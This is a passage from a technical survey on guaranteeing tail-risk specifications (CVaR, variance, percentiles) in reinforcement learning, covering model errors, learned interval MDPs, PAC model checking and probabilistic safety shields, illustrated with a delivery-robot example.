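The variance averages over all runs, so calculating it doesn't require dividing by α. It is the minimum of E[(X − c)²] over all constants c, and (X − c)² lies between 0 and R² for any c within the range of returns. Misplacing a fraction ε of the probability therefore changes the variance by at most R² · ε. In the example with 100 steps and a range of 1, the variance is off by at most 0.01, as is the mean.

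The square can still make this number large. If a crash injures somebody and so returns −1,000, the true variance of the fast route is about 10,100, and the model with half the crash probability gives about 5,100. Nearly all of the variance then comes from crashes, so getting their probability wrong by a factor of two makes the variance wrong by about the same factor. A variance limit therefore still depends on rare events, even though it doesn't involve dividing by α.

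### Why models are worst in the tail

Learned models are usually least accurate about failures because the data contain so few of them, which makes the simulation lemma more worrying. Of 200 deliveries, ten belong to the worst 5 per cent, and about two of those are crashes. The estimated crash probability has a standard error of 0.007, or 70 per cent of its true value. The estimated probability of an ordinary delivery has the same standard error, but that is only 0.7 per cent of its true value.

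Training tends to make failures even rarer in the data, because an improving agent stops visiting the situations in which it used to crash. Methods that set an error limit for each transition allow more error where data is scarce. In Ni and Lai's 2026 algorithm, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and it permits any distribution for an untried action.

Small errors in tail probabilities barely change the usual measures of a model's quality. Developers often train predictive models on the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. On the fast route, a model with the true crash probability of 0.01 has an average log loss of 0.056, and a model with the wrong probability of 0.005 has one of 0.058. A developer who compares the two models on a modest test set could easily miss this difference, even though the error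 in the crash probability determines whether the robot meets its specification.

So far the policy was fixed, and the model's errors could overestimate or underestimate its risk. When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, the errors become systematically biased toward underestimating risk, because the planner looks for policies with good predicted results, and a predicted result can look good because the model underestimates a risk.

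Suppose a delivery robot must cross 20 streets and can choose from five crossings on each. The true crash probability is 0.0005 at every crossing. The developer tests each of the 100 crossings 200 times and records about ten crashes. Around 90 crossings have no recorded crashes, and almost certainly every street has at least one of these. The planner chooses them, so the model predicts that the robot will never crash. In reality it crashes in about 1 per cent of deliveries, the same rate as if it had chosen crossings at random. The predicted mean is 10 instead of 9.9, a difference few people would notice, but the predicted CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10 instead of 8.

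Testing the chosen policy on the real streets would expose the mistake, but testing it on fresh runs from the model would not, because the model gives every crossing on the route a crash probability of zero. A model that pools data across crossings could avoid the mistake, since ten crashes in 20,000 attempts give the correct probability of 0.0005 for each crossing. But if one crossing were much more dangerous than the others, the pooled average would understate its risk.

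### CVaR as protection against model errors

There is an important argument on the other side. A planner that maximises CVaR already prepares for bad luck, and Chow and colleagues show that preparing for bad luck is equivalent to preparing for certain errors in the model. CVaR can be written as a worst-case mean:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of E[w · X], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The weight w multiplies the probability of each run. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights and may make any run up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. To lower the mean as much as possible, the adversary gives the worst fraction α of runs a weight of 1/α and all other runs a weight of 0. The mean is then the average over the tail.

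At α = 0.05, the adversary can make crashes on the fast route 20 times as likely. This raises the crash probability to 0.2 and lowers the mean to 8, which is the CVaR. A CVaR of 8 at α = 0.05 therefore also guarantees a mean of at least 8 in every environment where no run is more than 20 times as likely as in the model. For anyone who mainly cares about the mean, this is ample protection against a poorly estimated crash rate.

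The adversary has one budget for the whole run. If it multiplies the probability of one transition by 20, it cannot raise any others, and if it spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps, it can raise each probability by only 3 per cent. Chow and colleagues see this as an advantage over the usual robust MDPs, which allow the worst case at every step and so give very conservative results. They write each factor as if it depended only on the current transition, but their proof reweights whole runs, which may require factors that also depend on earlier events. An adversary whose factors depend only on the current transition can do no more harm than one without this restriction, so the CVaR is still a lower bound on the mean.

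*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to an agent that is unsure which environment it is in and assigns a probability to each candidate. The adversary can make both the bad environments and the bad luck within each of them more likely, again by a total factor of at most 1/α.

This protection applies to the mean, though. Someone who has to guarantee the CVaR itself has already used the factor 1/α for ordinary bad luck and needs a further allowance for the model. Suppose the real environment makes no run more than 1/β times as likely as the model does, and let u be this ratio for a given run. The CVaR in the environment is the smallest mean that weights w of up to 1/α can produce there. Each of these means equals a mean in the model with the weight w · u. The combined weight is at most 1/(αβ), and it still averages 1. It is therefore one of the weights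 that the adversary may use at the level αβ, so

CVaR_α(environment) ≥ CVaR_{αβ}(model).

No level above αβ would be safe in general, because the inequality becomes an equality when the environment produces only the worst fraction β of the model's runs, each 1/β times as often as the model does.

The rule fixes the first example. If the examiner allows for a factor-of-two error, β is ½ and the level for the model is 0.025. The learned model has a crash probability of 0.005, so its CVaR at this level is 10 − 10 · 0.005/0.025 = 8. The robot correctly fails the specification "CVaR at least 8.5". The drawback is that the test also becomes stricter for an accurate model. With the correct crash probability of 0.01, the rule gives a CVaR of 6 instead of 8.

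Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, state the rule with K in place of 1/β, which makes the new level α/K. But they apply the limit K to each transition separately, and the factors can multiply over several transitions. Suppose a delivery returns 0 if the brakes and the sensor both fail, and 10 otherwise. The model gives each fault an independent probability of 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. Each probability is off by a factor of two, so the rule lowers the level from α = 0.05 to 0.025, where the model's CVaR is 6. But the two faults occur together with probability 0.04, not 0.01, so the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2. The examiner would have to use a factor of four, which gives the level 0.0125 and the correct CVaR of 2.

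The safe factor can become very large over long runs. An error of at most 3 per cent in every transition probability can multiply to a factor of 19 over 100 steps, which turns a tail level of 0.05 into 0.0026. Ni and Lai also propose letting the tolerated factor depend on the state and action, so that a planner could allow for more error where it has less data. They compute their policies with a recursion over tail levels like the one by Chow and colleagues, so the values need a separate check for the reason Hau and colleagues found.

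### Outcomes that the model rules out

Reweighting can make a run more likely only if the model gives it a nonzero probability, because multiplying zero by twenty still gives zero. Ni and Lai state this condition in their 2024 paper, where the perturbed probability must be zero wherever the model's probability is zero.

This gap occurs where there is the least data. In 200 trial deliveries on the fast route, there is a 13 per cent chance of seeing no crash. If none occurs, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives crashes a probability of zero, and its CVaR is 10 at every tail level. Making α smaller usually makes a CVaR requirement stricter, but here it has no effect. As α approaches zero, the CVaR approaches the worst return possible under the model, which may be far better than the worst return in reality.

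An experiment by Chow and colleagues suggests that planning for CVaR can help even where the theorem does not apply. They computed two policies for crossing their map with 80 obstacles, one that minimised the mean cost and one that minimised the CVaR at α = 0.11. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half, to imitate errors in the map, and ran each policy 400 times. The mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. The cost of the CVaR policy's successful routes was only about 4 per cent higher.

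A likely explanation for this result is that the CVaR policy kept its distance from the known obstacles because its moves sometimes went astray, and the same distance helped when the obstacles had moved by one cell. That distance would not have helped against a new obstacle in the middle of the route. The equivalence with reweighting does not explain the result, because if the map shows a cell as free, entering it is never a collision in the model, however one reweights the runs. The 400 runs used only 20 different maps, so they are weaker evidence than 400 independent tests.

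One remedy is to give every unobserved outcome a small probability. A common rule adds one imaginary crash and one imaginary success to the record, which makes the crash probability 1/202, or about 0.005, after 200 clean deliveries. Allowing for this estimate to be too low by a factor of slightly more than two then covers the true value of 0.01. But the remedy works only for outcomes that somebody has included in the model. If nobody has considered that the robot might fall into a canal, the model has no state for that outcome, so the rule cannot give it a probability.

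Pariente and Indelman's bound does cover such surprises, because it moves probability to the worst possible return whether or not the model can produce it. After 200 deliveries that all returned 10, the probability of any lower return is at most 0.015 with 95 per cent confidence. If the worst possible return is 0, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is therefore at least 7. If falling into the canal would return −1,000, the bound from the same 200 deliveries guarantees only a CVaR of about −290.

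## Can a model learned from data carry the guarantee?

A proof on an estimated model covers a single set of probabilities, which is almost certainly not the real one. A safer method is to keep every model that fits the data and prove the property for the worst of them. If the real environment is one of these models, the property holds there too.

### Intervals and the worst case

The method has five steps.

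1. Take each action in each state n times, and count how often each next state follows.
2. Choose a total error probability δ, divide it among all transitions, and use each share to compute a confidence interval for that transition's probability.
3. Collect all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie in these intervals. The result is a robust MDP, and verification researchers call this kind an interval MDP.
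4. Compute the value of the property for the worst member of the set.
5. Report that value as a limit for the real environment, with confidence 1 − δ.

The fourth step is ordinary dynamic programming, except that an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities within the intervals. The adversary gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst next state. Suppose crossing a street leads to the far side (value 10) with probability between 0.90 and 0.96, a delay (value 8) with probability between 0.03 and 0.08, or a crash (value 0) with probability between 0.002 and 0.02. The adversary raises the probability of a crash to 0.02 and of a delay to 0.08, which leaves 0.90 for the far side and gives a worst-case value of 9.64.

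The fifth step works because the shares of the error probability add up to δ, so all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states this as a standard result, but its printed formula divides the width of the intervals by the number of transitions, which would make them narrower as the model grows. The formula should divide the error probability by that number instead.

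The confidence applies to the model, so it covers every policy at once, and a planner can search the robust MDP for the best policy without the bias that comes from choosing and testing on the same data. For the robot that must cross 20 streets, the estimated model gave most of the 100 crossings a crash probability of zero after 200 tests each. With 95 per cent confidence shared among all 100, the upper limit on the crash probability of each of these crossings is 0.037. In the worst case, a route with 20 such crossings ends in a crash in 53 per cent of deliveries, so the planner no longer rates it as safe.

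This answer is sound but far too pessimistic, since the true figure is 1 per cent. To certify "at least 5 with probability 0.98" this way, the developer would need about 7,500 crash-free tests of every crossing, or 750,000 in total. Testing one finished route directly takes 149 crash-free deliveries, or 2,980 crossings. The model needs more tests partly because it covers all routes, and partly because the adversary may set all 20 crossings to their upper limits at once, even though the data are very unlikely to be that misleading.

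### The cost for 1,000 states and 4 actions

Suppose an MDP has 1,000 states with 4 actions each, and any state can follow any other. It then has 4,000 state-action pairs and 4 million transitions. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of half-width c after

n = ln(2/δ_T)/(2c²)

samples, where δ_T is the error probability allowed for that one interval. For c = 0.01 and a single transition at 95 per cent confidence, n is about 18,400. If all 4 million intervals have to hold together, δ_T drops to 0.05/4,000,000 and n rises to about 94,500. Splitting the confidence 4 million ways therefore only multiplies the samples per action by five, because δ_T is inside a logarithm. Even if each action had only ten possible next states, n would still be about 71,400.

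All 4,000 pairs need these samples, 378 million in total. A fast simulator that can start in any state could produce them. If the examiner can only run whole episodes, each state must first be reached. If the best policy for reaching a state gets there in only one episode out of 10,000, sampling its four actions takes almost 4 billion episodes. On a physical robot, the examiner would also have to try dangerous actions in dangerous places. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) assumes that sampling may enter any part of the system, including unsafe states.

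Someone evaluating a single policy can leave a state unexplored if the policy rarely reaches it, and assign that state the worst possible return. If the policy reaches the state in one run out of 10,000, this lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by at most 0.2 per cent of the range of possible returns.

But a half-width of 0.01 is much too coarse for the tail of a long run. For runs of 100 steps, keeping the CVaR at α = 0.05 accurate to within a twentieth of the range requires an error of at most 0.000025 per step. Guaranteeing this with Hoeffding's inequality takes 15 billion samples for each action, even if the action has only two possible next states. Testing a fixed policy to the same accuracy with the DKW inequality takes about 295,000 runs, or 30 million steps, regardless of the number of states.

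The number of samples needed depends heavily on the choice of interval. If all samples of an action lead to the same next state, the Clopper-Pearson interval reaches a precision of 0.000025 after about 756,000 samples, a 20,000th of Hoeffding's figure. A learned model is therefore much more practical than the first calculation suggests in an environment where most actions have predictable results.

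### Runs without a time limit

If runs have a fixed length and a known worst return L, the examiner can allow for next states missing from the samples by letting the adversary assign the unexplained probability to an outcome with return L. If runs can go on forever, an arbitrarily small probability can determine the result.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on whole runs, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay upright". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a learned policy can have a PAC guarantee valid in every environment only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run meets the requirement.

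Their argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. The agent waits in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment the actions have swapped roles. The right action reaches the goal eventually with certainty, however small p is, and the wrong one never does. Until a sample leaves the waiting state, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in and can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

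N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05 that is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no finite number is enough for every environment. A simulator that can start in any state does not help, because the proof already allows for one.

A limit of 100 steps removes the difficulty. If p is one in a million, even the right action reaches the goal in at most one run out of 10,000, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference.

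Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached the same conclusion for the requirements "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They also adapt an earlier example in which a nearly perfect model leads to the worst possible policy. In the real environment, one action keeps the agent safe forever and the other certainly fails. The model replaces two probabilities of 1 with 1 − ε. Under the model, repeating the safe action eventually leads to failure, while the other action has a small chance of keeping the agent safe forever. The planner therefore picks the other action, and the agent's real probability of staying safe is 0 instead of 1. This happens for every ε above zero, so a more accurate model does not help unless it is exact.

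These results do not apply to percentile, variance and CVaR specifications for runs of bounded length, or to discounted returns, where late rewards count for almost nothing. They do apply to the long-run average, which Alur and colleagues note is also covered by their example. They also apply to the total cost until a goal, since an agent that incurs a cost of 1 per step and leaves with an unknown probability p at each step has an average total cost of 1/p.

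### Assuming a minimum transition probability

Yang, Littman and Carbin list several ways out, including requirements with a time limit, intervals that may turn out to be trivial, and prior knowledge of the environment. The most common prior knowledge in verification is a minimum transition probability, p_min, below which no possible transition lies. If a next state exists, n samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. The examiner can therefore rule out an unseen transition after

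n ≥ ln(δ_T)/ln(1 − p_min)

samples. For the model with 4 million transitions, this is about 1,800 samples per action if p_min is 0.01 and 18 million if it is one in a million. The assumption also limits the number of next states to 1/p_min, so the examiner knows among how many transitions to divide δ without knowing the number of states.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider knowing p_min, a lower bound on the transition probabilities, a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and for models written in the PRISM language one can read p_min off the description without building the state space. But a real street has no such description. Samples cannot confirm the bound either, because a transition with probability below p_min is likely to be missing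 from them.

If the assumed p_min is too high, the guarantee can fail. Suppose that, in the example of the hundred crossings, the developer assumes that p_min is 0.001, but each crossing really has a crash probability of 0.0005. For 95 per cent confidence over all 100 crossings, the formula requires about 7,600 samples of each. Each crossing then has a 2.2 per cent chance of showing no crash in its samples. The chance that the method declares at least one crossing crash-free is therefore 90 per cent, when it should be at most 5 per cent. A planner looking for safe crossings would choose the ones wrongly declared crash-free. For tail specifications, it is therefore dangerous to assume a p_min when runs are short enough to do without one.

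### Results on verification benchmarks

The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues computes an interval for the highest probability with which any policy reaches a goal. It needs only p_min and the ability to simulate runs from the initial state. In their experiments, each round simulated 10,000 runs, guided by the actions that still looked best, and then calculated the interval from the part of the model seen so far. Unvisited states count as failures for the lower limit and as successes for the upper one. The algorithm halves the allowed error probability in every round, so the interval is valid whenever the user stops.

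An earlier algorithm with the same assumption would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update on a model with 272 states. Ashok and colleagues' algorithm ran for at most 30 minutes per benchmark. The last two columns of the table give the width of the interval for the probability, so a width of 1 means the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Model | States | Width, number of next states known | Width, only p_min known |
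|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.06 |
| WLAN | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 0 | 0.03 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

The width was below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks when the number of next states was known. When it was not known, the width was below 0.1 on only 6. If the examiner knows how many next states an action has, it can stop looking for new ones once all of them have occurred. The adversary must then assign any unexplained probability to one of these states rather than to an imaginary failure. For the Rabin model, the algorithm found the exact answer after visiting 7 per cent of the states.

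A finite sample can produce an interval of width 0 only if the answer does not depend on the exact probabilities, for example because every possible next state leads to the goal with certainty. Half of the benchmarks were of this kind. They show that the method explores efficiently, but they provide little evidence of how well it estimates a small probability of failure.

Meggendorfer and colleagues removed benchmarks whose answer is 0 or 1 and looked for ways to get more out of the same samples. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson or a corrected version of the Wilson interval, another standard interval for proportions, cut the number of samples by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44 for transitions with a probability near one half, where all these intervals are widest. Using the structure of the model saved more samples. If an action has only two possible next states, one interval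 is enough for both. If the agent can move freely among a group of states, the probabilities inside the group do not affect whether it can reach the goal. Some other transitions do not affect the answer either.

The next table compares the number of samples the older method used with the number the improved method needed to produce an interval at least as narrow.

| Model | Width of the interval | Older method | Improved method |
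|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 |
| Zeroconf with deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 |
| CSMA | 0.11 | 9,240 | 637 |
| FireWire with deadline | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| WLAN with deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

Over nine benchmarks, the improved method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples than the older one. The comparison slightly favors the improved method, because Meggendorfer and colleagues enlarged its sample step by step and stopped as soon as the interval happened to be narrow enough. On the WLAN benchmark, the older method gave almost no information about the probability after 2.5 million samples, and the improved method gave an equally uninformative result with fewer samples.

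Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, extended the approach to the expected long-run average reward, again assuming only p_min. Their algorithm computes the result directly from the individual intervals and takes samples where they narrow it most. They rejected the more obvious method, which is to learn every transition to the same precision and then apply a general theorem on how much the average can change. The examiner would have to sample irrelevant transitions as carefully as important ones, and the theorem uses only the widest interval and ignores how the states are connected. They call the resulting bounds unusable in practice beyond a handful of states.

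### Tail specifications on a learned model

These methods cover the probability of reaching a goal and the expected average. No published method seems to compute a bound on the variance or CVaR from a learned interval MDP with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Algorithms that train policies on CVaR, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, have sample bounds, but those bounds describe how close training gets to the best policy. A method for bounding variance or CVaR from a learned interval MDP should still be possible for runs of bounded length, because the components it needs already exist.

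A percentile specification is the easiest case. If each state is augmented with the total return so far, "return at least v" means ending the run in a state whose total is at least v. This is a goal-reaching problem, so the existing methods apply.

For CVaR, the examiner can use the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold b, let S(b) be the largest expected shortfall below b that any model in the set allows, which dynamic programming on the augmented states can compute. If the real environment is in the set, then

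CVaR_α(X) ≥ max over b of { b − S(b)/α }.

The examiner can try any number of thresholds without dividing δ among them, because they all rely on the same intervals. Similarly, for any constant c, the worst-case value of E[(X − c)²] is an upper limit on the variance, and the examiner can pick the c that gives the lowest limit.

The augmented model may have millions of states, but it needs no additional samples if the rewards are known. The probability of a crash at a crossing doesn't depend on what the robot has earned so far, so all copies of a state share their data. The limit remains valid, but it may be more pessimistic than necessary because the adversary can choose a different probability for each copy at each step. It can therefore make a crossing more dangerous only on deliveries that have already gone badly, which no single real environment in the set does.

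The type of confidence interval affects the tail more than Meggendorfer and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 1.44 suggests. Suppose 5,000 trial deliveries on the fast route include 50 crashes. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.027 on the crash probability, which makes the worst-case CVaR 4.5 at α = 0.05. Clopper-Pearson gives a limit of 0.0127 and a worst-case CVaR of 7.5, close to the true value of 8. Getting the same CVaR with Hoeffding's inequality would take more than 200,000 deliveries.

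Exploiting the model's structure may save fewer samples for CVaR than for reachability. Moving within a group of states does not change whether the agent can reach a goal, but it does change the return if every step carries a penalty. It is therefore an open question how many samples a learned model needs for CVaR on realistic benchmarks.

### Percentiles over runs and over models

So far, the tail has consisted of runs in one environment, and the confidence 1 − δ has covered the uncertainty about that environment. An examiner can also treat the environment as random and ask about the worst models. The phrase "with probability 0.95" can appear in both kinds of statement, but it means something different in each.

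Suppose a company sells its delivery robot in many cities. The fast route has a crash probability of 0.001 in 95 per cent of them and 0.1 in the other 5 per cent. As before, a delivery returns 10 normally and 0 after a crash.

| Quantity at α = 0.05 | Value |
|---|---|
| CVaR over deliveries in an ordinary city | 9.8 |
| CVaR over deliveries in a dangerous city | 0 |
| CVaR over deliveries in a randomly chosen city | 8.81 |
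| Average of the mean returns in the worst 5 per cent of cities | 9 |

The third and fourth values both look reassuring. The third mixes bad luck with bad cities, as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* also does when it gives one adversary a single budget for both. The fourth picks out the bad cities but averages over the deliveries within them, so the crashes barely affect it. Customers in a dangerous city care about the second value. Similarly, the robot delivers "at least 5" with probability 0.994 in a randomly chosen city, but only with probability 0.9 in a dangerous one. It therefore meets the specification "at least 5 with probability 0.98" for a randomly chosen city but violates it for every customer in a dangerous one.

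Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, give a guarantee over a family of models whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. They sample parameter values, compute the best achievable result for each, and fit a polynomial that predicts the result from the parameters. With a stated confidence, the prediction is within a known margin for all but a fraction ε of the parameter values. They point out that this fraction is measured under the distribution from which they drew the parameters. If ε is 0.05, the dangerous cities could all be in the 5% for which the prediction misses by more than the margin.

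An interval MDP does not need a distribution over cities. Its limit applies only to the city that supplied the samples, so data from an ordinary city cannot support a limit for a dangerous one.

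## Can a shield enforce the specification in an unknown environment?

An interval MDP learned from data gives a limit that holds for every policy. A developer can use the model to check a finished agent or to build a shield, a component that restricts the running agent to policies that meet the specification. Because the proof is about the shield rather than the agent, it holds for any neural network, including one that is still learning.

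### Blocking unsafe actions

A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a shielding tool, notes that a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns.

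The first shields enforced absolute requirements, under which a bad event must never happen. An action is then safe if the agent can still stay safe from every state the action may lead to. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this local rule is safe and never interferes with an agent that would have met the requirement anyway. To apply the rule, the shield must know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), for example, assumes that the developer supplies both a model of all possible transitions and a fallback controller that is always safe.

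If nearly every action carries a small risk, an absolute shield blocks nearly everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one in the same state and blocks it only if it is much riskier. Heck and colleagues show that this rule guarantees nothing about the whole run. In one of their examples, every run ends with an unavoidable 0.1 risk of failure, and the agent has two earlier opportunities to take an extra risk of 0.1. If the shield tolerates any action that at most doubles the remaining risk, it allows both extra risks, because each raises the remaining risk only from 0.1 to 0.19. An agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271. To keep the failure probability of the whole run below 0.2, the shield needs a memory, because it can allow the second extra risk only if the agent declined the first.

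### Passing on a violation budget

The memory can be a single number, the violation budget, which is the probability of failure the agent is still allowed from its current state onwards. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds this budget to the state of a known MDP and starts it at the overall limit p. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. A failed state always has budget 1, and any other state needs a budget no smaller than the lowest failure probability achievable from it.

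Suppose the delivery robot has to cross two streets and must keep its probability of crashing to at most 0.02. At each street, it can wait for a green light, which carries no risk here, or cross directly. Crossing the first street directly leads to a crash with probability 0.01, to a dry second street with probability 0.5 and to an icy one with probability 0.49. Crossing the second street directly leads to a crash with probability 0.01 if the street is dry and 0.05 if it is icy.

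1. If the robot crosses the first street directly, the possible crash uses up 0.01 of its budget. The other 0.01 is spread over the 0.99 probability of reaching the second street, which gives a budget of about 0.0101 there in either weather.
2. On a dry second street, the robot may cross directly, because 0.01 is within its budget. On ice, it may do so with a probability of about 0.2 and must otherwise wait.

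The total crash probability is 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.49 · 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.0199. The robot could instead assign all the remaining risk to the icy street, giving it a budget of 0.0204. It could then cross directly there in two cases out of five, but would always have to wait on a dry street.

The limit holds because the expected budget never rises from one step to the next, so at the end of the run it is still at most p. Failed runs have a budget of 1 and all others have at least 0, so the probability of failure is at most p.

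It matters that the agent chooses the split in advance. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that sees only the current run and the agent's choices in it cannot both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. In their proof, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each of which has one action that leads to certain failure. With a limit of 0.5, a policy may take the fatal action in either state but not in both. A shield that sees the agent in one state cannot tell what it would have done in the other. Blocking the fatal action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it in both states lets an unsafe policy through. A violation budget avoids this problem because the agent has to assign 1 to one state and 0 to the other before chance decides.

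Without such an announcement, the designer must make an assumption about the branches the shield does not see. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, a shield that assumed the worst about these branches allowed the same actions as an absolute shield, while assuming the best led the shield to block only a few clearly dangerous actions. They got better results by starting with the safest actions and, after each episode, adding the agent's choices that kept the whole set safe. Adding them during an episode would invalidate the guarantee. All of these shields require known transition probabilities.

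### A shield for a learned model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the violation budget to unknown probabilities. They sample every action in every state and compute Clopper-Pearson intervals that all hold together with 95 per cent confidence. They then compute a robust value function β, an upper limit on the failure probability if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst that the intervals allow. For a failed state β is 1. For any other state s,

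β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions allowed for action a in state s. The calculation need not converge exactly. Any β that is at least as large as the right-hand side in every state is a valid upper limit.

The budget rule also uses the worst case. If y is the current budget, π(a) the probability of choosing action a, and v_a(s′) the budget that the agent assigns to s′ after a, then

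Σ π(a) · max over P of Σ P(s′) · v_a(s′) ≤ y.

A shield exists if β is at most p in the initial state. Otherwise, there is too little data or the task is too dangerous for the required limit.

In the example with two streets, suppose the data are consistent with crash probabilities of up to 0.013 for the first street and the dry second street, and up to 0.06 on ice. After crossing the first street directly, the robot has a budget of 0.007/0.987, or about 0.0071. It may now cross a dry second street directly in 55 per cent of cases and an icy one in 12 per cent. Previously it could cross the dry one directly every time. If the true probabilities are the original ones, the robot crashes with probability 0.016, so about a fifth of the permitted risk goes unused.

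By the soundness theorem, every policy that obeys the shield meets the specification in the real environment if the true probabilities lie in the intervals. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one allowed choice. The 95 per cent confidence covers all the policies the agent tries while learning.

The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so with a failure limit of 0.05, 10,000 training episodes may still include about 500 failures. The shield also offers no protection during data collection. In the experiments, the data came from a simulator.

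Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is not needlessly strict. For every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the intervals, the shield allows one with nearly the same return. If total returns lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

ε = d/(d + p − β(start))

and d is the largest error in β. An exact β gives no loss. If β is off by 0.001 and lies 0.01 below the limit p at the start, ε is 0.09 and the loss is at most 18 per cent of B.

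A further theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy for the true probabilities. With rewards between −Z and Z and a discount factor γ, the loss is at most 2Zε_T/(1 − γ), where

ε_T = ε + γ^T + (Tη + D)/(κ + Tη + D).

Here η is the largest total variation distance between a true transition distribution and one that the intervals allow, D is the resulting error in the exact value function, and κ is the margin by which some policy is safe under all allowed probabilities. The proof uses a policy that follows the best policy for T steps and then switches to a safe one, where T can be the value that minimizes the bound. As the number of samples grows, η and D approach zero, and so does the loss.

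This bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, limiting the loss to a tenth of the range of returns requires η to be about 0.00002 or less, even if ε and D are zero. Estimates from 20,000 samples of a random transition are far less precise than that. The soundness theorem avoids this problem because it holds for intervals of any width.

### Tests in six small environments

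Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and the game Pacman.

| Environment | Requirement | Required probability | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | At most 50 fast transfers in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Danger level never exceeds 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
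| Gridworld with medics | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay one more step | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Pacman, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

A failure can involve more than a single bad state, as the fourth requirement shows. The method works for any requirement whose violations become certain after finitely many steps, and it adds a small automaton to the state to track progress.

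The Pacman tasks show how a shield can work in an environment much larger than its model. The map has 28 free cells, so there can be up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. The shield ignores the coins because they affect the reward but not the danger. Ignoring features is always sound if they do not affect safety, but the optimality theorems also require that the history of the remaining features determine the ignored ones. Pacman meets this condition because his path determines which coins are left. The condition fails in the alternative streaming task, where the shield ignores a buffer that fills and empties at random.

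The experiments compared four shields. One used the exact probabilities, one treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two used the robust method, one with a known list of possible transitions and the other with only a minimum transition probability. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. At 20,000 per pair, the plain gridworld, with 225 states and five actions, would need 22.5 million samples.

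With small and medium samples, the shield built on observed frequencies often missed the required probability, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide to build any robust shield. With few samples, the robust shields also greatly reduced the agent's reward, but the results approached those of the exact shield as the samples grew. Part of this loss may come from the implementation, which does not let the agent choose how to split its budget and instead adds the same margin to β in every next state, like the equal split between dry and icy streets above.

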